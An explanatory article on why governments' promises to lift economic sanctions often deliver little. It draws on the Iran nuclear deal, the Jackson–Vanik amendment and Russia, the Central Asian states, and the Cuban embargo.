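# Why promised sanctions relief often fails to arrive

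## How a promise to lift sanctions becomes trade, and where it can stop

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on trade, finance or investment with a foreign state, company or person, usually to punish conduct or press for a change in it. The government imposing them is the sender, and whoever they are imposed on is the target. They range from a ban on nearly all trade with a country to a freeze on one person's bank account. According to *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease 2026), the United States has used economic pressure more often than any other country since the Second World War. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most US financial sanctions.

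Governments that impose sanctions often promise to lift them, typically in return for a concession such as limits on a weapons programme. Keeping that promise takes both legal and economic relief. Legal relief is the change in law, order or licence that makes a forbidden transaction lawful again. Economic relief is the trade, payments and investment that follow. A government can grant legal relief with a signature, but economic relief depends on banks, insurers and manufacturers, which it can permit to trade but can rarely compel. The Dutch institute Clingendael observed in *The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025) that scholars and officials have paid much less attention to lifting sanctions than to imposing them.

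### Two hundred aircraft

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany. In return the other parties promised relief from sanctions, and the United States promised to allow sales of airliners to Iran. Iran's fleet was old and had suffered a series of accidents. Even European planemakers needed US permission to sell Iran new aircraft, because their aircraft contain American parts.

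In January 2016 the US government announced that it would license aircraft sales to Iran case by case, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Iran sanctions update*. Iran then ordered 200 aircraft: 100 from Airbus, 80 from Boeing and 20 from the French-Italian maker ATR (The National, *US exit from nuclear deal and renewed sanctions thwart Iran aviation ambitions*). The first Airbus reached Tehran in January 2017, and Airbus (2017) stressed that it was acting under OFAC licences.

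On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the agreement. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin gave the planemakers 90 days, until 6 August, to end their sales. ch-aviation's *Washington orders suppliers to axe Iran aircraft contracts* reported that Boeing had delivered nothing. An Iranian official quoted in Tasnim News Agency's *Iran Stands Firm on Plane Contracts* said Iran had received 16 aircraft, three from Airbus and 13 from ATR, which is 8% of the order.

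The aircraft promise had to get through four steps:

1. The government must have the legal power to lift the measure. Here it did, since OFAC could license the sales.
2. It must use that power. OFAC did issue licences.
3. Firms must return. The planemakers signed contracts within months.
4. The relief must last long enough for the business to happen. It lasted about two and a half years, too short a time to build and deliver most of a 200-aircraft order.

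Other promises fail earlier, because the negotiators who make them can't lift all the sanctions themselves. As nuclear talks with Iran were getting under way, Rosenberg and Kahl (2013) pointed out in *The Great Unwinding* that American negotiators could ease only some US sanctions on their own, and that lasting relief would depend on a sceptical Congress. Lifting European sanctions required the consent of all 28 member states, and lifting UN sanctions required a Security Council vote.

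A more recent promise stalled at the second step. In a memorandum of June 2026, after months of war, the United States promised to make Iran's frozen funds abroad fully available. Apparently no money had moved in the weeks after the signing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026), a survey of US sanctions law. American officials insisted on controlling how Iran spent the money, and Iran rejected that.

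### Five ways to lift a US sanction

How long legal relief lasts depends a good deal on the instrument that grants it. American officials have five main instruments, listed here roughly from least to most durable.

| Instrument | Who grants it | Who can undo it | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General licence | OFAC | OFAC | Same day, without notice |
| Waiver of a statutory sanction | The president or a delegated official, after making the finding that the statute requires | The same office, under the same or a later president | Same day, or on expiry if nobody renews it |
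| Removal from a blocking list | OFAC | OFAC, by listing the person again | Same day, once officials have a case |
| Revoked executive order | The president | Any later president, by a new order | Same day, given a declared national emergency |
| Repealed statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Congress, by a new statute | Months or years, though a president can impose similar limits by order |

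A general licence is a published authorisation that lets anyone carry out a defined class of otherwise forbidden transactions. A specific licence, the kind the planemakers needed, covers one applicant. Under federal regulations (eCFR), OFAC may revoke any licence "at any time", generally without public notice, a comment period or a delay. On 22 June 2026, OFAC announced General License X in *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026), allowing the production, delivery and sale of Iranian oil until 21 August. After fighting resumed around the Strait of Hormuz, OFAC withdrew the licence on 7 July, about two weeks into its two-month term, in *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License* (2026). The replacement, *General License X1* (2026), gave traders ten days to wind down, barred new purchases immediately and required any payment owed to a blocked person to go into a blocked account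 in the United States.

A waiver is a temporary executive decision not to apply a statutory sanction, and the statute stays in force. Congress usually lets the president waive sanctions on grounds of national security or national interest, and sometimes requires advance notice. The president can revoke a waiver just as easily. On the day Trump left the JCPOA, the State Department sent Congress the revocations of the waivers that had provided much of Iran's relief. Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics, quoted in SupplyChainBrain's *Trump's U-Turn on Iran Sanctions Would Unravel Decades of Curbs*, expected the relief promised in 2026 to have the same weakness, with the administration facing "an uphill battle" to make it permanent without new legislation.

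OFAC's main blocking list names people and organisations whose property under US jurisdiction is frozen and with whom Americans may not deal. A listed person can petition for removal, either by arguing that OFAC had too little basis for the listing or by showing that circumstances have changed. The person can also offer remedies, such as a resignation or a corporate reorganisation. OFAC must answer in writing, but the regulation sets no deadline. To put someone back, officials have to find again that the person meets the criteria. That is a modest obstacle. When the United States restored its Iran sanctions in November 2018, it designated more than 700 people, entities, aircraft and vessels in one action. (The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, has a procedure of its own.)

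Executive orders imposing sanctions rest mostly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. A president can revoke such an order without Congress, unless Congress has set conditions, and a successor can issue a new one the same way. Trump's August 2018 order against Iran relied on an emergency that President Clinton had declared in 1995 and that presidents had renewed every year since. So if a president revokes an order but leaves the emergency in place, the next president can reimpose the sanctions without declaring a new emergency.

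Repeal lasts longest because reversing it takes another act of Congress. But unless Congress also narrows IEEPA, a president can declare an emergency and impose much the same restrictions by order. Repeal still removes restrictions written into statute, which the executive can end only if Congress acts or the statute's conditions are met.

The conditions a law sets for lifting sanctions can be far wider than the deal being negotiated. Most of a 2010 US sanctions act against Iran ends 30 days after the president certifies that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has dismantled its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its ballistic missiles. An agreement about uranium alone cannot meet those conditions. Under two 2022 US trade laws against Russia, the president must certify, among other things, that Russia has reached a peace accepted by Ukraine's government, and Congress then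 has 90 days in which it can block the relief by joint resolution (Tama 2025, *How Congress Can Shape America's Use of Economic Sanctions*). Tama advises Congress to keep some flexibility, because a target that faces a rigid law may see little reason to give way.

Senders have a reason to prefer the instruments at the top of the table, because they want to restore sanctions quickly if the target cheats. This quick return of lifted or suspended sanctions is called snapback. Rosenberg and Kahl recommended in 2013 that any relief for Iran include provisions for automatic reinstatement. But easy reversal also helps a sender that changes its mind or its government. President Biden eased sanctions on Cuba in the last days of his term, and Trump reversed the key steps that same month, as CEPR's *Sanctions Watch January 2025* (2025) recorded. Allowing snapback only after a proven violation would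 distinguish cheating by the target from a change of policy by the sender, but none of the first four instruments sets that condition by itself.

### Lawful business that nobody does

Even after the law changes, firms may stay away, partly because US sanctions come in two layers. Primary sanctions apply to Americans and to transactions that touch the United States, including a payment between two foreign companies that passes through a bank in New York. Secondary sanctions penalize foreign firms for dealings with a sanctioned target outside the United States, and the usual threat is loss of access to the American financial system. Relief often removes one layer and leaves the other. The JCPOA lifted many secondary sanctions on Iran but left most primary ones in place, and major European banks declined Iranian business even after the US Secretary of State encouraged them to take it.

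Overcompliance means refusing lawful business because it seems too risky or too expensive to check. It can be rational, for reasons that the lawyer Nicholas Turner set out in *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (2025), a chapter in a volume edited by Joy Gordon. The possible penalty is huge, the rules are ambiguous, and losing one customer costs little by comparison.

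Turner's starkest example is Afghanistan. US sanctions applied to the Taliban, not the country as a whole, yet after the Taliban took power in August 2021, banks and suppliers refused to handle aid, citing sanctions. The Treasury issued general licences within weeks and three more in December, but some banks and suppliers reportedly still held back. OFAC had made the legal position on humanitarian shipments about as clear as it could, so the case suggests that clearer licences alone do not bring firms back.

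Raynor (2022), in *The shadow of sanctions*, traced part of the shortfall in promised relief to reputational risk, the harm a bank expects from being seen with a formerly sanctioned client. Firms also consider what could happen if a deal collapses. Under a 2012 law, companies listed on US stock exchanges must report certain Iran-related activities to the securities regulator. A company that used General License X would therefore have created a public record that a future Congress could examine. Turner argues that such worries hurt investment most, because finding partners, banking channels and permits can take years. A trader, by contrast, can sell a cargo of oil in a two-week window.

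### What a promise is worth

The four steps reduce to a simple product, with the first two combined into the chance that the law changes:

value delivered = value promised × chance the law changes × share of firms that return × share of the period the relief lasts

Each factor is conditional on the one before it. The share of firms is the share that return once the law has changed, weighted by the business they would do. The last factor is the fraction of the promised period for which relief lasts, given that firms have returned.

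In a hypothetical case, a promise is worth 100 to the target, the chance of legal change is 0.8, 40% of the business returns, and the relief lasts half the promised period. The target can then expect 100 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 16, about a sixth of what the sender offered, though no single factor looks disastrous. Even if legal change were certain, the result would be only 20.

A target will accept a concession that costs it 50 if it expects 100 in return, but not if it expects 16. Richard Nephew, who worked on Iran sanctions for the US government, wrote in *The Hard Part* (2018) that targets who see sanctions as permanent respond very differently, and probably less usefully for the sender, than targets who expect their compliance to end them. Political scientists treat this as a general problem of coercion, which Pauly (2025) calls the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. A threat works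 only if the target also believes that giving in will spare it.

The formula simplifies in two ways. It spreads the benefit evenly over time, but trade starts slowly. Iran's aircraft arrived slowly while the licensing policy was in force, so short-lived relief can deliver less than its duration would suggest. The formula also treats the factors as independent, although they affect one another. A bank that expects a licence to end soon will not come back, so a legal change that is easy to reverse lowers the share of firms that return as well as the duration of relief. Repeal should raise both, but Congress is harder to move than OFAC, so the chance of any legal change falls.

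### Controls with no condition to meet

All of this assumes that the target can do something to earn relief. OFAC says on its page for delisting requests that the ultimate goal of sanctions is "to encourage changes in behavior". But Kilcrease distinguishes such pressure from measures that constrain another country's capabilities "without an expectation of behavior change". These measures are denial controls, export restrictions meant to limit what a rival can do regardless of its conduct. The Cold War model was CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its partners tried to keep cutting-edge military technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares CoCom with today's controls on China.

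A denial control has no obvious end point. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain technologies but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, as quoted in JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China*. That aim sets no condition that China could meet by changing its behaviour. Sanctions on Iran's nuclear work at least imply an outcome that would satisfy the sender. Lifting a control meant to protect a lead means giving up the aim, so the first factor in the formula depends more on how the sender sees its own interest than on anything the target does.

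In practice, it can be hard to separate controls meant to change a target's conduct from those meant to deny it technology. Washington put many Chinese companies on the Entity List for helping Russia evade export controls, which they could stop doing. In 2025 it also began to bargain with both kinds of control. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China that year as leverage. It lifted the restriction weeks later in a deal over rare-earth minerals that also let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip there under licence. The paper argues that such bargains have made US controls less credible, because allies and rivals can no longer tell which ones protect security and which are open to negotiation. For a target, however, the bargains are evidence that a denial control can end,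 though the sender sets new terms each time.

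## Jackson–Vanik: a trade restriction that outlasted its purpose

The Jackson–Vanik amendment, a section of the US Trade Act of 1974, withholds normal tariffs from communist and formerly communist countries that stop their citizens from emigrating. A target could meet this condition, and the United States found Russia fully compliant in September 1994. Yet Congress did not release Russia from the law until December 2012, almost entirely for reasons unrelated to emigration.

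### A tax on leaving

A country with most-favoured-nation status faces the same US tariffs as America's other trading partners. US law has called this status normal trade relations since 1998. The United States suspended it for the Soviet Union and nearly every other communist country in 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). By 1972 President Nixon was willing to restore it as part of détente, the easing of Cold War tension.

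That August the Soviet government began charging emigrants for their state education. Moscow presented the fee as compensation for a brain drain, but its main targets were Jews who wanted to leave for Israel or the West (Speedie, *Jackson-Vanik*, 2010). For some professionals the fee exceeded ten years' salary, according to The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper.

In October 1972 Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed tying Soviet tariffs to free emigration. The threat seems to have worked before it became law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Reassessing the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* dates the end of the Soviet emigration tax to late 1972. The Politburo was still discussing the tax on 20 March 1973, four days after Jackson put his amendment before the new Congress, but by then it was choosing between repealing the tax and applying it selectively. Leonid Brezhnev,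 the Soviet leader, had never fully supported the tax and worried about its effect on trade. The EastWest Institute's *The Next Round on Jackson-Vanik* describes how he lobbied senators in person in Washington that June.

Congress went ahead anyway. Moscow, the Nixon and Ford administrations and Jackson's allies negotiated over the text, and Yungblyud and Ilyin (2020) reconstruct those talks in a Russian journal article. President Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975.

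The Jackson–Vanik amendment, section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974, bars normal tariffs and US government credit for any non-market economy that denies its citizens the right to emigrate, puts more than a nominal tax on emigration or its paperwork, or charges citizens more than a nominal sum for wanting to leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR) Status for Russia and U.S.-Russian Economic Ties* (2013) explains how a country could regain normal tariffs.

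| Route | What it takes | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | The president finds that waiving the tests would promote free emigration | One year at a time, unless Congress blocks it by joint resolution |
| Finding of full compliance | The president finds that the country meets all the tests | As long as the president reconfirms it twice a year and Congress does not overturn it |
| Release | Congress passes a law for that country, and the president proclaims permanent status | Until Congress changes the law |

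The first two routes also require a trade agreement that Congress has approved, so even a country that complied fully earned only a renewable status. This is legislative lock-in, in which Congress writes a restriction into a statute and the executive cannot end it alone. Repealing the amendment for everyone looked harder still, because Congress would probably have had to repeal all of Title IV, the part of the act that contains it. Congress therefore released countries one at a time, and each release needed its own majority.

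### Did the amendment help anyone leave?

The figures below for the years to 1975 come from a paper in the Reagan Library, which warns that such statistics vary widely. Those for 1979, 1985 and 1986 come from the news agency JTA's report *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*. The 1980 figure is calculated from the 58% fall that the EastWest Institute reports.

| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union | Events |
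| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 1,000 | |
| 1971 | 14,300 | |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Education tax begins in August |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Congress debates the amendment |
| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress still debating |
| 1975 | 13,209 | Amendment in force from January |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Peak of the Cold War years |
| 1980 | about 21,500 | After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1985 | 1,140 | |
| 1986 | 914 | |

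Emigration fell by 35% in the law's first year. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, thought Congress had caused the slowdown. A newspaper editorial of the time, *Emigration Of Soviets Is Slowed*, agreed, saying that Moscow had rejected a large trade agreement because it resented an American attempt to dictate its domestic policy. But emigration had already fallen by 42% in 1974, before Ford signed the act. The amendment may also explain part of that earlier fall, since Moscow could see the bill coming, but the figures cannot separate its effect from that of the general cooling of relations.

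The 1979 peak is hard for both sides to explain. The amendment was in force when 51,320 people left that year, so it did not stop emigration. But the Soviet Union did not get normal tariffs in return, and it did not sign the trade agreement that the law required until 1990. JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* describes emigration rising and falling with the overall relationship between the two countries. The recovery after 1986 fits that pattern. The Los Angeles Times' *Offshoot of New Soviet Policy* forecast more than 6,000 departures in 1987 and linked the increase to glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness.

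The Forward's *Push Russia on Human Rights*, a 2012 opinion piece defending the amendment, credited it with 1.5 million departures from the Soviet Union over 18 years. That total includes everyone who left after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, many of whom might have left without the law. A more modest claim is that the amendment drew the world's attention to Soviet Jews. According to a 2005 study by Lazin, as summarised by the Israeli educational site Nativ, scholars remain divided, and some think the law hindered emigration and weakened American bargaining power.

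The best evidence that the amendment influenced Soviet policy probably comes from before it passed, when the Politburo backed away from the education tax. At the time, Soviet leaders could still hope to win normal tariffs by making concessions.

### Eighteen years of new reasons

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the emigration problem largely disappeared. Russia got normal tariffs under a waiver from June 1992 and under a finding of full compliance from September 1994. Congress barely objected to the renewals. But Russia wanted termination, an end to the legal basis of the restriction, which required a vote in Congress.

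Presidents kept promising to release Russia from Jackson–Vanik. Bill Clinton did, and in November 2001 George W. Bush wrote to the chairman of NCSJ, an advocacy group for Jews in the former Soviet Union, that Russia "merits permanent normal trade relations status". NCSJ also supported release. In late 2009 Barack Obama called repeal one of his administration's top foreign policy priorities.

Congress meanwhile moved the goalposts, adding conditions after Russia had met the original one:

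- **Poultry.** In 2002 NCSJ testified for release at a House hearing. The American Farm Bureau Federation refused to endorse it until Russia lifted a ban on American poultry. Joe Biden, then a senator from Delaware, a major poultry state, objected on similar grounds, and the effort stalled.
- **Iraq.** In 2003 Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, blamed weak support in Congress partly on Russia's failure to back the United States in Iraq, and partly on meat again.
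- **Human rights and piracy.** By 2011 the list also included car-investment rules, copied films and music, and political repression, as Griswold and Petersen of the Cato Institute (2011) set out in *Trading with the Bear*. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that release without human rights reform was "simply not an option".

The Forward's *Release Russian Jewry From Jackson-Vanik* observed that Congress had passed the law to make Moscow allow Jewish emigration but was now keeping it to make Moscow accept chicken imports. Richard Perle, who helped write the amendment as an aide to Jackson, was unsympathetic to the Russian government, but he called it "a corruption of the legislation" to pretend that the provisions still applied to Russia, according to the Wilson Center's *Jackson-Vanik after Russia's Accession to the WTO*.

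US grievances against Russia were often real. Russia's new poultry rules of January 2010, for example, cut US poultry exports to the country by almost 70% within two years. But these grievances do not fully explain the delay, because Congress released other countries from the restriction despite their problems. It released Ukraine in 2006, in an act that noted continuing concerns, including antisemitism. Russian leaders resented the comparison with Ukraine more than most.

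The politics of a vote on Russia were different. Russia already had normal tariffs, so American exporters stood to gain little from release and few lobbied hard for it. Farmers had a reason to withhold their support. Members of Congress who voted yes would be helping an unpopular government and could expect little credit from voters. Keeping the law also gave Congress leverage over the president. Jeffrey Mankoff of the Council on Foreign Relations called the complaints about trade "political theater rather than actual substance", and the economist Anders Åslund thought the amendment survived because Congress could use it to irritate the administration.

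### Release, with a new sanction attached

Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 22 August 2012, after a 19-year application, gave the United States a commercial reason to lift the restriction. WTO members must grant one another normal tariffs immediately and unconditionally, but Jackson–Vanik made Russia's tariff status depend on yearly review. The United States therefore invoked "non-application", which meant that WTO rules did not apply between the two countries. Firms from every other member now had better access to the Russian market than American firms did, as USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Ron Kirk Hails Senate Vote* (2012) acknowledged.

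Russia had promised, for example, to cut its tariff on wide-body aircraft from 20% to 7.5%. The EastWest Institute estimated that keeping the amendment would cost $9–10 billion a year in lost benefits. That looks high, since US exports to Russia totaled only $8.3 billion in 2011. They would have had to more than double, while the estimates that Griswold and Petersen cite had them doubling over five years. Even a much smaller loss gave American companies a new reason to press for Russia's release from the amendment.

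The House Ways and Means Committee's *Russia's Accession to the World Trade Organization* (2013), the transcript of a June 2012 hearing, records both attitudes. The Republican chairman, Dave Camp, wanted a bill that only lifted the amendment for Russia, since "we would give up nothing, not a single U.S. tariff". Sander Levin, the senior Democrat, agreed that the amendment had served its purpose, but he asked for provisions on trade enforcement, sanctions over the death of Sergei Magnitsky, and a delay before the floor vote to see whether Russia would help stop the killing in Syria.

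Magnitsky was a Russian lawyer who had uncovered a tax fraud and died in pretrial detention in 2009. The Obama administration did not want to link his case to the repeal of Jackson–Vanik. Its ambassador in Moscow, Michael McFaul, called it a "weird linkage", and officials feared that Russia would retaliate by withholding cooperation on Iran and on supply routes to Afghanistan. But the administration needed votes in Congress to end the restriction. The House passed the combined bill 365 to 43 on 16 November 2012, the Senate passed it 92 to 4 on 6 December, and Obama signed it on 14 December. The law ended Jackson–Vanik for Russia and Moldova and imposed sanctions on people linked to Magnitsky's imprisonment and death.

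There was a decent case for replacing Jackson–Vanik with the Magnitsky sanctions. *After WTO Membership* (Cohen and Riley 2012) argued that Congress should pass new human rights legislation instead of stretching an old trade law beyond its use. Prominent members of the Russian opposition also wanted the amendment replaced with selective sanctions on abusive officials, which are better aimed than a restriction on a whole country's trade. From Moscow's point of view, though, the reward for 18 years of compliance on emigration came with a penalty for something else. The clearest concession Congress won by holding out came from the Obama administration, which accepted the Magnitsky sanctions. Russia made its promises on tariffs in the WTO negotiations.

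### How much harm did it do?

The amendment probably did Russia little economic harm before 2012. Conditional status brought the same tariffs as permanent status, and Russia was very unlikely to lose it. US exports to Russia rose from $2.4 billion in 2002 to $10.7 billion in 2012, though the amendment was in force for nearly all of that time. US imports from Russia rose from $6.8 billion to $29.3 billion, but the Congressional Research Service attributes most of that growth to higher oil and gas prices. Russia also sold mainly raw materials and energy, which typically face low or zero tariffs.

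Åslund saw more damage, arguing that the amendment had helped make the United States a "least favored trading partner" of Russia, accounting for only 4% of Russia's trade. Stephen Sestanovich, a former US diplomat, thought the ill will had barely affected commerce and expected no real benefit from ending what he called "symbolic friction". The trade figures support Sestanovich's view, but they don't include investments that the yearly renewals deterred.

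Symbolic harm still matters to a government that wants to make further deals. The Moscow Times' *The Russian Graduate* argued that Bush's pledge to help Russia into the WTO did not sound credible to Russians while the Cold War amendment remained. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, raised the amendment with Secretary of State Hillary Clinton when she visited Moscow in 2010. In terms of the four steps from promise to trade, Russia got the trade but not the promised change in law, because the presidents who made the promise could not carry it out. By making the restriction nearly harmless, the waiver also removed most of the pressure to repeal it.

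### The case for keeping the lever

Human rights advocates had a serious reason to resist release, since a government can let people emigrate and still jail its critics. They argued that Congress should not give up lasting leverage for one concession, because it might never regain that leverage. The Moscow Times (2012) recalled that Natan Sharansky, a former Soviet political prisoner, opposed repeal when Soviet reforms were new because he thought repeal would endanger them. In 2020, two American non-governmental organisations urged senators to press the State Department to stop certifying Tajikistan as compliant because its human rights record was getting worse. Perle favoured releasing Russia but keeping the statute for countries that do restrict emigration.

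In a speech that the Carnegie Council quotes, McFaul, a long-standing advocate of democracy promotion, saw "no causal relationship" between keeping the amendment and human rights in Russia. The amendment gave Congress little leverage because Russia was certified every year. Congress had no penalty to lift, and it could threaten to reimpose one only by treating emigration as a problem when it was not.

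Congress still had a remedy after it released Russia from Jackson–Vanik. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States suspended Russia's permanent normal trade status. Belarus, which was still subject to yearly waivers, lost its normal tariffs that year too, so the yearly review gave Washington no obvious advantage. Russia's permanent status had lasted less than ten years, and the 2022 trade laws set conditions for restoring it that go far beyond free emigration. In September 2026 the House sent President Trump a further package of Russia sanctions, according to PBS News' *House passes sweeping Russia sanctions bill, sending it to Trump* (2026).

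The leverage argument could also justify keeping the restriction indefinitely, because some other grievance will nearly always exist. If any grievance is reason enough to keep it, a country gains nothing by meeting the written condition, and the next target has less reason to comply.

### Who is still covered in 2026

Jackson–Vanik still applies to eight countries. Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan get normal tariffs on a temporary basis, Turkmenistan by waiver and the others by findings of compliance. Belarus, Cuba and North Korea do not get them. American presidents have certified Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan as compliant since 1997, and since the early 2000s members of Congress have introduced bills to release them from the restriction.

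Hardly anyone in Washington now defends the restriction on the five countries. Senators of both parties introduced a repeal bill in November 2025 (Office of Senator Daines, *Daines, Risch, Murphy, Shaheen Introduce Bill to Increase American Prosperity*, 2025). Asked about the amendment in 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio answered, "It's a detriment. We'd like to see it removed" (The Times of Central Asia, *Washington Links TRIPP and Jackson-Vanik Repeal in Push Toward Central Asia*, 2026). According to the same article, yearly renewal adds risk to mines and railways that investors plan over decades. That may be so, but Kazakhstan still signed agreements worth about $17 billion with American companies in November 2025.

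In July 2026 Steve Daines, the bill's lead sponsor, hoped that Congress would pass it by the end of the year, according to the Uzbek news agency UZA (2026). That same month Galkin (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *Profil* that Washington was ready to drop the law if Central Asian countries opened their markets to American goods. This condition is new and unrelated to emigration. The restrictions were still in force in September, when an American lawmaker again called for an end to those on Kazakhstan (Kemelova, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

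### Cuba: wide conditions and no waiver

Jackson–Vanik had a narrow condition and a waiver. The Cuban embargo has neither, so it is much harder to lift. The embargo began as an executive measure, and President Kennedy extended it to all trade in 1962. In 1996, after Cuba shot down aircraft belonging to an American non-governmental organisation, Congress passed the Cuban Liberty and Democratic Solidarity Act (often called the Helms–Burton Act), which wrote into law the restrictions in force on 1 March 1996.

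Alpert (2026), a former State Department lawyer, explains in *Congress: Give the President Discretion to Remove the Cuba Embargo* how the embargo can be suspended. The president must report to Congress that Cuba has a transition government. That government cannot include Fidel or Raúl Castro. It must have legalised all political activity, released all political prisoners and committed itself to free elections within 18 months, and it must be working towards independent courts and trade unions. The act has no general waiver for the national interest. President Clinton signed it but warned that these provisions could impose "overly rigid constraints" on foreign policy.

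His successors could make only limited changes. In 2015 and 2016 Obama restored diplomatic relations with Cuba and loosened the rules on travel, remittances and some payments. But a president cannot add to the 12 categories of permitted travel, and a 2000 law bans tourism. Obama's policy directive listed the statutes among the main obstacles to normal relations.

The sanctions lawyer Robert Muse argues that a president could simply declare the embargo over, or let it lapse by not renewing the Trading with the Enemy Act, the wartime law behind many of the rules. Rubio maintains that the 1996 act requires a political transition first, according to Belly of the Beast's *Rubio*. Obama wanted normal relations and still worked within the 1996 limits, which counts against Muse's view, but no court has had to decide the question. Trump did not test Muse's theory either, and on 20 August 2026 he extended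 the wartime authority to 14 September 2027, according to Colon's *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year* (2026).

Trump has added to the embargo. In January 2026 he declared a national emergency over Cuba and threatened tariffs on countries that supply it with oil. A further order, *Imposing Sanctions on Those Responsible for Repression in Cuba* (Federal Register, 2026), followed on 1 May, and *Five Paths for Cuba After the US Midterms* (Silva, 2026) notes more sanctions on 5 November. These measures rest on emergency powers, so Trump could lift them himself in a deal with Havana. He could not offer to lift the codified embargo, as Chatham House's *How far will Trump push Cuba?* (2026) also points out.

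Alpert wants Congress to let the president waive the embargo for reasons of national security. Bills from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative James McGovern would go further and repeal the embargo laws, while a Republican bill would keep Cuba on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism until a transition government takes power (Castillo 2026, *U.S. Congressional Agenda 2027*). Congress can repeal sanctions quickly when it wants to, as it did for Syria. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill to end the Cuban embargo.

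## Iran: sanctions a president could waive but not repeal

Congress wrote waivers into most of its sanctions laws on Iran, unlike the Cuban embargo, which has no general waiver. President Obama used those waivers in January 2016 to suspend sanctions that Congress would not have voted to repeal. The same laws let President Trump restore the sanctions in 2018 without a vote.

### What the United States promised in 2015

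Under the JCPOA, the United States promised to "cease the application" of a list of nuclear-related sanctions once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed that Iran had taken its agreed steps. It also promised to ask Congress to end those sanctions for good eight years after Adoption Day (18 October 2015), or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles stayed in force.

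In the later promise, the United States committed only to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate". Congress itself promised nothing, so an administration could keep its word by sending Congress a bill, even if the bill failed. The EU made a stronger commitment to pass a regulation terminating its nuclear-related economic and financial sanctions on the day inspectors confirmed Iran's steps. The UN Security Council was to terminate its earlier resolutions at the same time, according to the Congressional Research Service.

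The deal was also informal. In November 2015 the State Department told a member of Congress that it was not a treaty, an executive agreement or even a signed document. Yet the "U.S. Administration" promised in the text not to reimpose the listed sanctions during the deal's 15-year life, which ran far beyond Obama's term.

Obama had little choice but to go around Congress. The House voted against the deal by 269 to 162, and 58 senators opposed it (Jaffer 2019, *Elements of Its Own Demise*). A treaty would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

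### Seventeen provisions and eight waivers

Secretary of State John Kerry signed the waivers in October 2015, and they took effect on 16 January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps. *Taking Steel Seizure Seriously* (Estreicher and Menashi, 2017) lists the waivers, citing Kerry's letter to Congress.

| Law | Sanctions provisions waived | Waiver clauses used |
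| --- | --- | --- |
| Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act of 2012 | 13 | 4 |
| Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act of 2012 | 2 | 2 |
| National Defense Authorization Act for 2012 | 1 | 1 |
| Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

Every waiver had an expiry date. Under the law that accounts for 13 of the 17 provisions, a waiver lasts at most 180 days. To renew it, the president must send congressional committees a report giving a national security reason.

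On the same day, Obama revoked four executive orders and part of a fifth, and OFAC took more than 400 people and organisations off its sanctions lists. The delistings also affected foreign banks. A 2010 law penalises them for dealing with certain listed Iranian parties, including most of Iran's major banks. Once OFAC takes an Iranian bank off the list, that penalty no longer applies to dealings with it, even though the law has not changed.

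OFAC issued General License H, which let foreign companies owned or controlled by Americans do business with Iran. Other authorisations covered imports of Iranian carpets and food, and airliner sales to Iran.

### What termination would have taken

Section 401 of the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA) sets the conditions for ending most of the law. The president must certify that Iran has given up its weapons programmes, has stopped supporting terrorism, and no longer qualifies as a state sponsor of terrorism, which the United States has listed it as since 1984.

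The president can take Iran off that list in two ways. One is to find that Iran's leadership and policies have fundamentally changed, that it is not supporting terrorism and that it has promised not to in future. The other is to give Congress 45 days' notice and state that Iran has supported no terrorist act for six months and has made the same promise. An ordinary diplomatic deal could meet the second set of conditions, but they do not address Iran's missiles, which section 401 also covers.

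Other laws use the same conditions or add to them. The section 401 certification would also end the 2012 sanctions on foreign banks that deal with Iran's central bank. To end the main sanctions in the Iran Sanctions Act, the president must also certify that Iran "poses no significant threat" to the United States, its interests or its allies. A set of human rights sanctions would end only if Iran freed everyone it jailed over the 2009 election, prosecuted the killings that followed and publicly committed to an independent judiciary.

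To waive many of CISADA's sanctions, by contrast, the president needs only to find that a waiver is in the national interest.

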